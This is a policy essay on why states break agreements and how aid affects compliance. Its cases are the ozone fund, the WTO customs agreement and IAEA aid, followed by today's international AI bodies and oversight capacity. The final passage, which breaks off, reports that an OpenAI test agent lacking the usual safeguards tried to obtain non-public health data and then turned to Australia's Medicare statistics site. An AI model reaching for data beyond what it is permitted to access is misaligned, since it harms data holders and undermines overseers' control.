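A government may break an agreement because it lacks the means to keep it or because it expects to gain by cheating. Training and money can solve the first problem but may do nothing about the second. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about which is more common, and the answer affects how much an international body can achieve by helping its weaker members.

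### Why do states break agreements?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom set out to violate a treaty. Governments choose carefully what they sign, and their officials then mostly follow the rules out of routine, because reconsidering whether to comply each time would waste effort. When a state does fall short, Chayes and Chayes first look for explanations other than deliberate violation: the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the changes it requires take time. Others call this the managerial school because it treats non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish.

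How much a state's capacity matters depends on what a treaty requires. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, since only states conduct such tests. But to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, a state has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors, scientists and money. Rich states can also fall short. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among the most willing and able to control such exports.

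Chayes and Chayes defend the idea that states generally comply with their obligations as a useful working assumption. They do not claim to have proved it, and they think nobody could measure it. They also warn that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. The members of the whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

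In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is usually good but doubt that this tells us much. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than orchestras with many, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and tend to avoid those they expect somebody to break.

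To allow for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. Many treaties with excellent compliance are shallow. SALT II, a Soviet-American arms agreement, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

Their model is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a simplified version shows why depth matters. Suppose that a treaty is worth *b* per round to a country, that cheating brings an extra one-off gain of *c*, and that the other side responds by suspending the treaty for *T* rounds. If the country values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as:

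*c* ≤ *b* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵀ)

Let *d* be 0.95. If the treaty is worth 10 per round and cheating brings an extra 15, a suspension of two rounds is enough to deter it. If a deeper treaty is worth 20 per round but cheating brings an extra 100, the suspension has to last six rounds, three times as long. In the article's own example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two rounds of punishment can support a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

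Some violations have nothing to do with capacity, so training would not prevent them. A naval treaty of the 1920s allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but it built two of nearly 36,000 tons.

Other cases can be read either way. For decades, oil tankers discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after 1978, when governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water. Managerial writers point out that an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks, while Downs and colleagues note that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

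If Chayes and Chayes are right, help should noticeably improve compliance wherever a willing government lacks staff or equipment, even without threats. Downs and colleagues would expect help to work while obligations are light, but to work less well as obligations get heavier unless the punishment for cheating also grows.

The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution gives little support to the managerial view, which holds that states break agreements mainly because the rules are unclear, the deadlines are too short or they lack the capacity to comply. The protocol's text was clear, its members had enough time, and those with more political capacity did not comply any better. But most members were European states with working bureaucracies, and a lack of capacity is more likely to matter in poorer states. Help can also be a form of enforcement, because a body that pays in instalments can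 withhold the next one if a member doesn't comply.

### The Montreal Protocol: paying the added cost

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had produced and used most of these chemicals. China and India, where most families did not yet own a refrigerator, saw little reason to give up a cheap gas and buy substitutes from companies in the countries that had caused the damage. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still did not join.

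China and India had a strong bargaining position, because their growth alone could have offset much of what other countries were cutting. In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up what became the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to Chayes and Chayes, no earlier treaty had committed its parties to pay a significant part of developing countries' added costs of compliance.

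The fund pays what it calls incremental costs. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $1 million on new equipment and $200,000 on a more expensive gas, but saves $50,000 on maintenance. The incremental cost is $1.15 million. The fund can pay for that, but not for an extra production line the owner wants.

The fund also helps countries build the capacity to carry out the protocol. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts found that they lacked the knowledge to collect the data. The fund now supports national ozone offices, which gather these figures, issue import licences, and train customs officers and repair technicians.

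Donors and recipients govern the fund jointly, with seven seats each on its 14-member Executive Committee. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. The fund has its own secretariat, while the Ozone Secretariat serves the negotiations. This largely avoids the WTO's problem of having the same officials advise a country and host its talks.

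The treaty states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the help they receive. If a country cannot meet its obligations because that help is inadequate, it can notify the secretariat. Nobody can then start a non-compliance procedure against it while the parties consider the matter. The fund pays for larger plans in stages and can reduce later payments if a country misses its targets.

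The Montreal Protocol has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Downs and colleagues were unimpressed by its early record. They cite economists who thought the protocol largely recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and note that most of the reductions came before ratification.

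This criticism fits rich countries in the late 1980s better than it fits developing countries later. Developing countries' use of CFCs was still growing when they agreed to end it by 2010, so they had to depart much further from what they would otherwise have done. But the fund was not the only cause. The protocol also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and substitutes became cheaper and easier to get over the same period. Nearly every developing country was eligible for help, so there is no good comparison group for separating these causes.

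Self-reported compliance can also be wrong. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China had received more from the fund than any other country. Emissions fell after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown, which suggests that monitoring was still necessary despite the funding.

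The same arrangement now covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the coolants that replaced many ozone-depleting gases. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate, so in 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them. AllAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified it. Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The fund has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million per country.

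These results are promising, but they come from the easiest stage. For most developing countries, the first target was only to keep HFC use from rising above a generous baseline, and their first actual cut is due in 2029. The data are also in doubt, since atmospheric measurements of one gas, HFC-23, do not match the emissions governments report.

Donors have agreed to give less even though the later cuts will cost more. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier periods. The protocol's technical panel had estimated the need at between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, so the sum covers roughly 40 to 60 per cent. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones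 de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the amount did not match real needs. If countries still comply with the next round of cuts, the fund may matter less than its supporters think.

### The Trade Facilitation Agreement: no help, no deadline

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement is meant to move goods across borders more quickly and cheaply. It requires members, for example, to publish their customs fees and let traders appeal against customs decisions. In 2004 developing countries agreed to negotiate on trade facilitation, the last remaining "Singapore issue", on condition that they would not have to apply rules they still lacked the capacity to carry out. Members adopted the text in Bali in December 2013, and it took effect in February 2017.

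Each developing country sorts the agreement's provisions into three categories:

- **Category A:** provisions that it will apply as soon as the agreement takes effect, or within a year if it is one of the least developed countries.
- **Category B:** provisions that it will apply after a transition period, by a date it chooses itself.
- **Category C:** provisions that it will apply after a transition period and for which it first needs outside help.

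A country might list publishing its fees under A because it can do that at once, and an appeals process under B because it needs three years to set one up. Under C, it might list a computer system that lets traders submit all their documents in one place, because it needs a donor to finance the system. It tells the other members what help it needs for the system, reports which donor has agreed to provide that help, and then commits to a final date.

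If the project runs late, the country can ask for more time. The first extension is automatic if it is no longer than 18 months, or three years for a least developed country. If the country still lacks the capacity after that, a group of independent experts examines the case and makes a recommendation. Least developed countries also get a grace period before anyone can bring a formal dispute against them.

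The agreement thus changes who bears the risk that help will not arrive. Under the WTO's 1998 initiative on intellectual property, the deadline was fixed even though help was voluntary, whereas category C delays the obligation until help arrives. But donors have promised help only on terms they agree with each recipient, so no donor owes a specific sum. The WTO runs a small facility that looks for donors and can provide modest grants if none comes forward, but these grants are too small to pay for a national computer system.

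By the mid-2020s, members' notifications implied that roughly four fifths of all the commitments were in force. This figure relies on dates that governments submit, which have not been checked at every border post. Rich countries had to apply everything from the start, while the least developed countries were well behind the average. In 2015, WTO economists forecast that full implementation would reduce trade costs by about 14 per cent on average.

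Members that set their own deadlines are like the orchestra in Downs and colleagues' analogy choosing its own repertoire, so a high compliance rate may partly reflect cautious dates. A government also has reason to put a provision it could manage alone in category C, because that is how it asks for help. The agreement is fairly shallow too, because most countries gain from faster customs whether or not their neighbours do the same. It therefore provides good evidence that help and flexible dates can make members willing to sign, but weaker evidence that they would secure compliance with a rule that governments wanted to break.

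### The IAEA: can help make the problem worse?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them cooperation in using it.

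Much of this cooperation comes through the agency's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. Most of its projects have little to do with weapons. They include radiotherapy for cancer patients and the release of sterilised insects to wipe out pests, a method that helped rid Zanzibar of the tsetse fly in the 1990s. The programme's main fund depends on voluntary contributions, with a target of around €90 million a year in the early 2020s, while the agency pays for inspections mainly from the dues that all members owe.

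Unlike the help in the other two cases, this help mostly doesn't make it easier for states to comply. The agency does train some of the accountants and inspectors a state needs to keep track of its nuclear material. But a cancer clinic does nothing for safeguards, and is instead part of what the state gets in return for accepting them.

Some of the aid supports the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. A country needs many of the same skills to make a bomb. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow classified the agency's past projects by purpose. They found that states that received more fuel-cycle aid were more likely to have a nuclear weapons programme, after allowing for other factors associated with such programmes.

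This has at least two possible explanations. The aid may have trained the scientists and made a weapon seem more achievable, or governments that already wanted a weapon may have asked for fuel-cycle projects because they were useful or provided cover. Statistical controls can only partly account for the second possibility, because such governments have good reason to hide their intentions. In either case, the agency would have been wise to screen these requests carefully.

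Research on other kinds of nuclear help is divided. Matthew Fuhrmann found a similar link for civilian nuclear cooperation between pairs of states, especially when the recipient faced a security threat. Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a civilian power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but also makes a secret effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Miller studied power programmes rather than IAEA aid, so both findings could be true. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a handful of countries can sway any statistical result.

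The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold aid. In 2007 its board suspended 22 of 55 projects involving Iran, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. Two years later, American government auditors complained that Iran, Syria, Sudan and Cuba had together received more than $55 million in technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007. Many developing countries see the aid as something they were promised in a bargain, so such complaints look to them like an attempt to take it back.

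### What did the help achieve?

| Question | Multilateral Fund | Trade Facilitation Agreement | IAEA technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it widen membership? | Very probably, together with the trade ban | It helped to win consensus | Unclear |
| Did it improve compliance? | Probably, by an unknown amount | Plausibly, for light obligations | Little reason to expect it |
| Did it shift bargaining power? | Over how to spend the money, less over how much | Over deadlines | Little sign of it |
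| Could the capacity do harm? | Very little | Very little | Yes, for fuel-cycle skills |

The ozone fund is the best evidence that aid widens a treaty's membership, because China and India refused to join the ozone treaty without money and joined soon after it was offered. The IAEA's aid gives states less reason to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since they can receive it without joining. India and Pakistan have both received this aid while staying outside the treaty and building nuclear weapons.

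Wider membership can also limit cooperation. Downs and colleagues suggest that some bodies might achieve deeper cooperation by admitting only states that will rarely need to break the rules. That would not have worked for protecting the ozone layer, because a few large countries outside the treaty could have spoiled the result for everyone. It makes more sense for trade, where members can lower tariffs among themselves and keep most of the benefit.

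In the first two cases, the weaker states had bargaining power before they got any help. China and India could threaten to keep using CFCs, and developing countries could refuse consensus on customs rules. India used its veto again in July 2014, when it held up the Trade Facilitation Agreement until it received assurances about its public food stocks. These states used their power to win aid, so the aid was not the source of that power. The national ozone offices may since have made small countries better negotiators, because they employ people who follow the subject all year, but no one has measured this. States with weaker threats, such as those with tiny markets, may not get similar terms on their own.

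Much of this help was not capacity building in the strict sense. China already had engineers who could redesign a refrigerator, but it had no reason to bear the cost until the fund gave it one. One test of whether help builds capacity is whether a government that already wanted to comply would still need it. A poor country that wants to report its CFC imports may still need somebody to teach its customs officers how to identify the gas, whereas a profitable factory that could afford new equipment needs only compensation.

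Training is wasted on a government that does not want to comply. Payments have to continue for as long as compliance is costly, and they can reward the wrong behaviour. Under a separate UN scheme that issued carbon credits, some factories earned so much by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, that they made more of the product whose manufacture creates it.

Compliance aid left both sides better off in the worked example, on the assumption that the recipient could use its new ability only to carry out the agreement. This is nearly true of a customs computer but much less true of experience with uranium. The IAEA could reduce the risk of misuse by offering help with radiotherapy unconditionally while requiring stricter inspections for fuel-cycle projects. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to make a similar distinction between kinds of help.

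## Do today's international AI bodies host talks or build capacity?

The ozone, trade and nuclear bodies all had treaties that members might need help to carry out. Most international AI bodies have no such treaties yet. Several did not exist two years ago, and so far they mainly host meetings, publish evidence and promise training. Their members already disagree about which of these should come first.

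### The UN's dialogue and its missing money

The UN General Assembly called for AI capacity building before it had a forum for AI. On 1 July 2024 it adopted resolution 78/311 without a vote. The resolution, which China proposed and more than 140 states co-sponsored, encourages governments to help developing countries with skills, infrastructure and access to the technology. It was only a recommendation, so it obliged nobody to pay, and it set up no fund.

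A year later, on 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share lessons. One of its stated aims is to close the digital divide, but the mandate provides only for discussion.

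The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the Co-Chairs' Summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The UN's official event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also gives 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. All 193 UN members could attend, so by the organisers' count about 30 sent nobody.

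The Geneva meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated text. According to the abstract in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw emerging agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", and that this takes sustained investment. They thought the UN itself could offer "a distinctive convening platform", which is the forum role. South Centre, in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), had asked for more than that. It wanted capacity building with financing and a way to measure progress.

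The main proposal for funding capacity building is a Global Fund for AI. A UN advisory body suggested one in 2024, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Contributions would be voluntary and could come from governments, companies or foundations. The target is more than four times what governments have agreed to provide for the ozone fund for 2027 to 2029. However, CADE's account of the Geneva summary records calls for investment but no pledge to the AI fund. Any donors who did contribute could steer or stop the money, much as they could at the WTO.

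Another UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union, has turned to companies. In July it launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 people, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Rwanda, Namibia and Togo sit on it with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The companies can afford to help these people, and would also gain customers.

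The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet provided for any session after that. One of the new co-chairs is the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, among the smallest UN members. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expects a review between October 2027 and August 2028, at which governments could renew the Dialogue, let it negotiate agreed outcomes, or close it. He thinks its value lies in legitimacy, because the UN is the only place where every country can take part. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, and such countries tend to make the same argument. It supports the forum role, although developing countries usually ask for capacity building.

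### Who wants capacity building first?

Before the Geneva session, the organisers consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first.

This is probably because most UN members are developing countries, which would receive the help, while a university in California or a campaign group in Brussels would not. The people who sent submissions were also not a random sample of any group. A group that ranks safety first may still want capacity building, since a regulator who learns to read a safety test adds to both safety and capacity.

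The bodies that governments have already built differ in similar ways. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen international AI instruments and institutions. None of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its agenda, but six of the other seven did.

The Scientific Panel's first report, presented in Geneva, helps explain why. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. These figures cover only the biggest machines, and a government without one can rent time on somebody else's, but the owner can raise the price or end the contract.

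Computing power is material capacity, and a country could gain a good deal of it without becoming any better at negotiating, because a new data centre does not give a ministry anyone who can judge a draft standard. The panel's report traces the divide to countries' ability to influence how AI develops, which takes trained people and capable public institutions as well as access to the technology. In a United Nations transcript, one speaker warns that rules would reproduce inequality if they assumed every country had specialised regulatory expertise. The speaker proposes letting countries phase in their obligations as their institutions allow, much as the WTO's customs agreement does.

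Countries other than the two leaders could also pool what they have. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends coalitions that share computing resources and expertise, and cites a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. These coalitions would improve their members' outside options, though they would still be sharing a tenth of the large machines. Chatham House proposes that the UN link such initiatives in a "Dialogue of Dialogues", but accepts that this could not bind the United States or China.

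The panel has 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's job of providing evidence. The WTO's experience offers some support for their caution, since its Secretariat lost some members' trust partly by publishing judgements nobody had asked for.

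Their silence, though, is a bigger problem for governments without their own AI specialists, which have nobody to work out what the report's findings imply for their laws.

The panel avoided recommendations, but doubts about it remained. Two days after the presentation, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence. A panel that stays out of policy can still have members with commercial or political ties.

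The United States objects to the panel's existence. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The White House still sent an adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

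### A new organisation in Shanghai

China supports the UN process and has also set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance.

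The agreement's first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No member of the G7 or the EU signed. Eight more states signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by 9 November, when *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reported that China had become the first to ratify. Russia has since accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

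WAICO has a Council of members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The ministry's announcement of the signing doesn't mention how members will vote or who will pay. If every state has one vote, the Caribbean island of Dominica will have as many votes as China. But if China provides most of the budget, the other members may hesitate to outvote it.

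Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finished their comparison in June, before the signing. They marked each institution out of five, according to whether it had published its charter, defined who its members were, set rules for voting, and had its own budget and secretariat. WAICO scored one, the joint lowest. It now has a charter, a list of members and, at least on paper, a secretariat, so it would score three or more. The UN's Dialogue and panel scored three.

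They also scored each body's priorities by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN bodies 0 and the EU's AI Act −2. WAICO's signed agreement refers to developing AI in a "safe" direction, which might justify another half point for safety. That would lower its score to +1.5, still well on the development side.

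The same paper predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, that it would set no political conditions for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies. The first prediction has held so far. So has the second, since the conference statement that BRICS Africa Channel reproduces opens WAICO to all countries. Brazil and Serbia belong to both groups, and Serbia hosted the Global Partnership's summit in 2024. The overlap is still small, as predicted, but these two governments evidently did not think they had to choose between the groups.

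China's most specific promise is 5,000 AI training and research places for developing countries over five years. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad, reports it in Asia Times (2026), along with plans for cooperation centres for groupings such as the African Union and the Arab League. If the 134 countries in Oweke's old bloc shared the places equally, each would get seven or eight a year. That might be valuable to a ministry where nobody understands AI, though it would hardly affect who owns the supercomputers. Because the pledge is China's own, its delivery also depends on Beijing, whatever the Council decides.

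Members have begun to use WAICO as a forum too. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, where Iranian officials called for affordable access to computing power and AI models and condemned "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Iranian term for sanctions. The summit gave Iran a chance to make these demands, but a place on a training course will not provide the chips it needs for computing power.

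### Clubs, and a dialogue for two

The United States prefers smaller groups. Its State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and Panama, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24.

Pax Silica also has a budget for projects. In July the State Department invited applications for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The plan starts with a pilot at Panama's ports and customs service of a system that verifies and speeds up shipments of chips and critical minerals. The system would improve Panama's customs technology while letting Washington trace its supply chain. Strong states have more reason to fund this kind of help with compliance than other kinds of help.

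The members of a third, more technical group compare methods and run joint tests. Ten countries and the EU agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in 2024 by linking their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members were then Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

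Of these groups, the network comes closest to building oversight capacity, the ability to judge safety tests, incident reports and inspection results on frontier AI without being able to build such models. Poor countries generally have very little of this capacity. But the network shares its methods mainly among governments that already have testers, and Kenya was its only African member. Guey and colleagues scored its emphasis on development at zero.

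The United States and China, which have most of the computing power, also talk to each other directly. In late September 2026 they announced an AI dialogue, which *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports would come with a channel for AI incidents. *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* (The Business Times) interprets the dialogue as a pragmatic effort to put guardrails on their technology race. Neither country needs much help building capacity, and a small forum may well suit urgent questions, but it leaves out every other country. If the two ever agreed on rules, other countries might have as little choice about accepting them as developing countries had at the end of the Uruguay Round.

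| Body | Members | Forum role | Capacity-building role | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Hosts discussion; co-chairs write a summary | Discusses needs | UN support; no grant fund |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Supplies shared evidence | Informs governments, without advice on policy | UN support |
| Global Fund for AI (proposed) | Not settled | None | Skills, data and computing power | Voluntary; $3 billion target |
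| WAICO | 38 signatories | Council of members | Training and joint projects | No budget in the signing announcement; China pledges 5,000 places |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 10 in December 2025 | Compares testing methods | Joint tests, among members | Members pay for their own institutes |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Summits on supply chains | Port and customs technology | US grants of $1–50 million |
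| US–China dialogue | 2 | Direct talks | None announced | The two governments |

Nothing in the capacity-building column is mainly about teaching weaker states to negotiate, so a state could accept every offer in the table and still send only one overworked diplomat to New York. When governments in Geneva ranked capacity building first, they were probably thinking of computing power and skills, and the donors are offering some of both.

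### Does one donor's help buy influence?

China answers that WAICO belongs to all its members. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South's call, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the launch and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. China's ambassador in Washington has even invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The invitation carries little risk for China, though, because the United States is unlikely to accept.

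Critics think the help serves another purpose. A contributor to a discussion at CEIAS, a Central European research institute, says WAICO was built to normalise Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance, and worries that Serbia has lent it early legitimacy. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. Officials who learn on Chinese systems from Chinese teachers, for instance, may later buy those systems and write national standards that fit them.

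Sceptics disagree about what WAICO is. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, suggests that it may be a mistake to start by treating it mainly as a norm-setting body, since governance and standards are only one part of its work. At a Brookings discussion in July, some participants dismissed it as an exercise in optics. They also said that few African countries had taken part, but ten of the 29 signatories are African, so this seems wrong unless they meant senior politicians. Qazi thinks that the training meets a real need and that Beijing is also building influence where Washington used to lead.

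Help gives a donor influence if the recipient values it, the donor can take it away, and nobody else offers a substitute. China can take away training places, because it can decide each year who gets them. It can't take back open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, once a country has downloaded them, although that country may still want the next version. Participants at Brookings thought that Chinese capacity building had so far come more through open-weight releases than through diplomatic promises.

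Some countries have more sources of help to choose from than others. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, so it can take help from both and use each as leverage with the other, as African governments did when Chinese loans gave them an alternative to the World Bank. Sudan, which signed the WAICO agreement two weeks after Kazakhstan, probably has fewer offers to compare.

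A government that worries about depending on Shanghai for training has similar reasons to worry about depending on Washington. Pax Silica's project money also comes from a single donor. Since the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories have wanted reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models.

It is too early to say how much influence either country has gained. The WTO's donors mostly failed to win agreement by providing training, but the same may not be true of AI. A better test would be whether a WAICO member that publicly disagrees with Beijing keeps its training places, and whether the teachers come from more than one country. Comparing how members and other states vote on AI at the UN would not settle the question, because governments that already agreed with China were more likely to join.

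Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely become a caucus, where developing countries agree on a common position and take it to larger forums. That would build negotiating capacity, which the other bodies mostly neglect. But the member with the most experts usually writes the first draft, and in WAICO that will be China. The members could arrive in New York next May with a joint position on AI governance, and it would be worth checking whether that position includes any demands China would prefer not to meet.

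## What should a body overseeing frontier AI do for its weaker members?

Governments now offer one another computing power, training places and customs software, but hardly any help in judging whether a powerful new model is safe. No international body has the job of overseeing frontier AI. If states created one, most members would have no company able to build a frontier model and would depend on test results from a few companies in the United States and China.

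### Learning to judge models or to build them?

A country can oversee frontier AI without being able to build it. Most countries have an aviation authority whose officials can read an accident report, ask the manufacturer for missing data and ground an aircraft, though very few have ever built an airliner. An official with the same kind of oversight capacity for frontier AI can notice that a company tested its model for dangerous answers in English but not in Swahili, or gave the model ten minutes for a task on which an attacker would spend all night.

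The ability to train frontier models, or to run them on one's own machines, is material capacity, and it costs vastly more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) estimates that if trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. The investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Even in 2027, a single run may cost $1 billion, according to a forecast cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji 2026). The $3 billion that the UN seeks for its proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for three such runs. Running somebody else's model is much cheaper, but it still takes chips, electricity and good internet connections, and only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the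 internet.

Governments also disagree about who should have the chips. The United States and its allies restrict exports of the most advanced ones, mainly to keep them from China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference by a committee of mostly Chinese experts, lists such controls among the causes of mistrust. An oversight body that handed out advanced chips would take a side in this dispute.

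The chips can also be misused, since they can train a model to find new medicines or one to attack power grids. A finished model can be stolen and copied. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had reached the security level at which it could probably keep out organised criminals, and a newly equipped ministry is unlikely to do better. The International Atomic Energy Agency's aid for the nuclear fuel cycle went disproportionately to states with weapons programmes, which is a reason for caution with chips too.

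Oversight skills carry some of the same risk. Someone who learns to test whether a model can hack a bank also learns something about hacking banks. But a body can limit its most sensitive tests to a few people, whereas it cannot easily control what a government does with ten thousand chips.

A more serious objection is that weaker members may want something other than oversight capacity. Knowing that a model is unsafe doesn't give a government a better one to use, so this capacity does little for its outside option. In *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), Cai and Guan of Fudan University in Shanghai point out that debates about frontier safety hardly mention crop warnings, health screening or multilingual teaching, the uses many developing countries need most. A body that only taught officials to read safety tests could serve its donors' priorities more than its members'.

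Development banks and other agencies can pay for clinics and data centres, but the oversight body would be the one with the test results and the people who understand them. Help with oversight would therefore be the hardest kind for members to get elsewhere.

### What happened to Australia's Medicare portal?

An event in 2026 shows what a state without a frontier laboratory may face. In an internal test, OpenAI set an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

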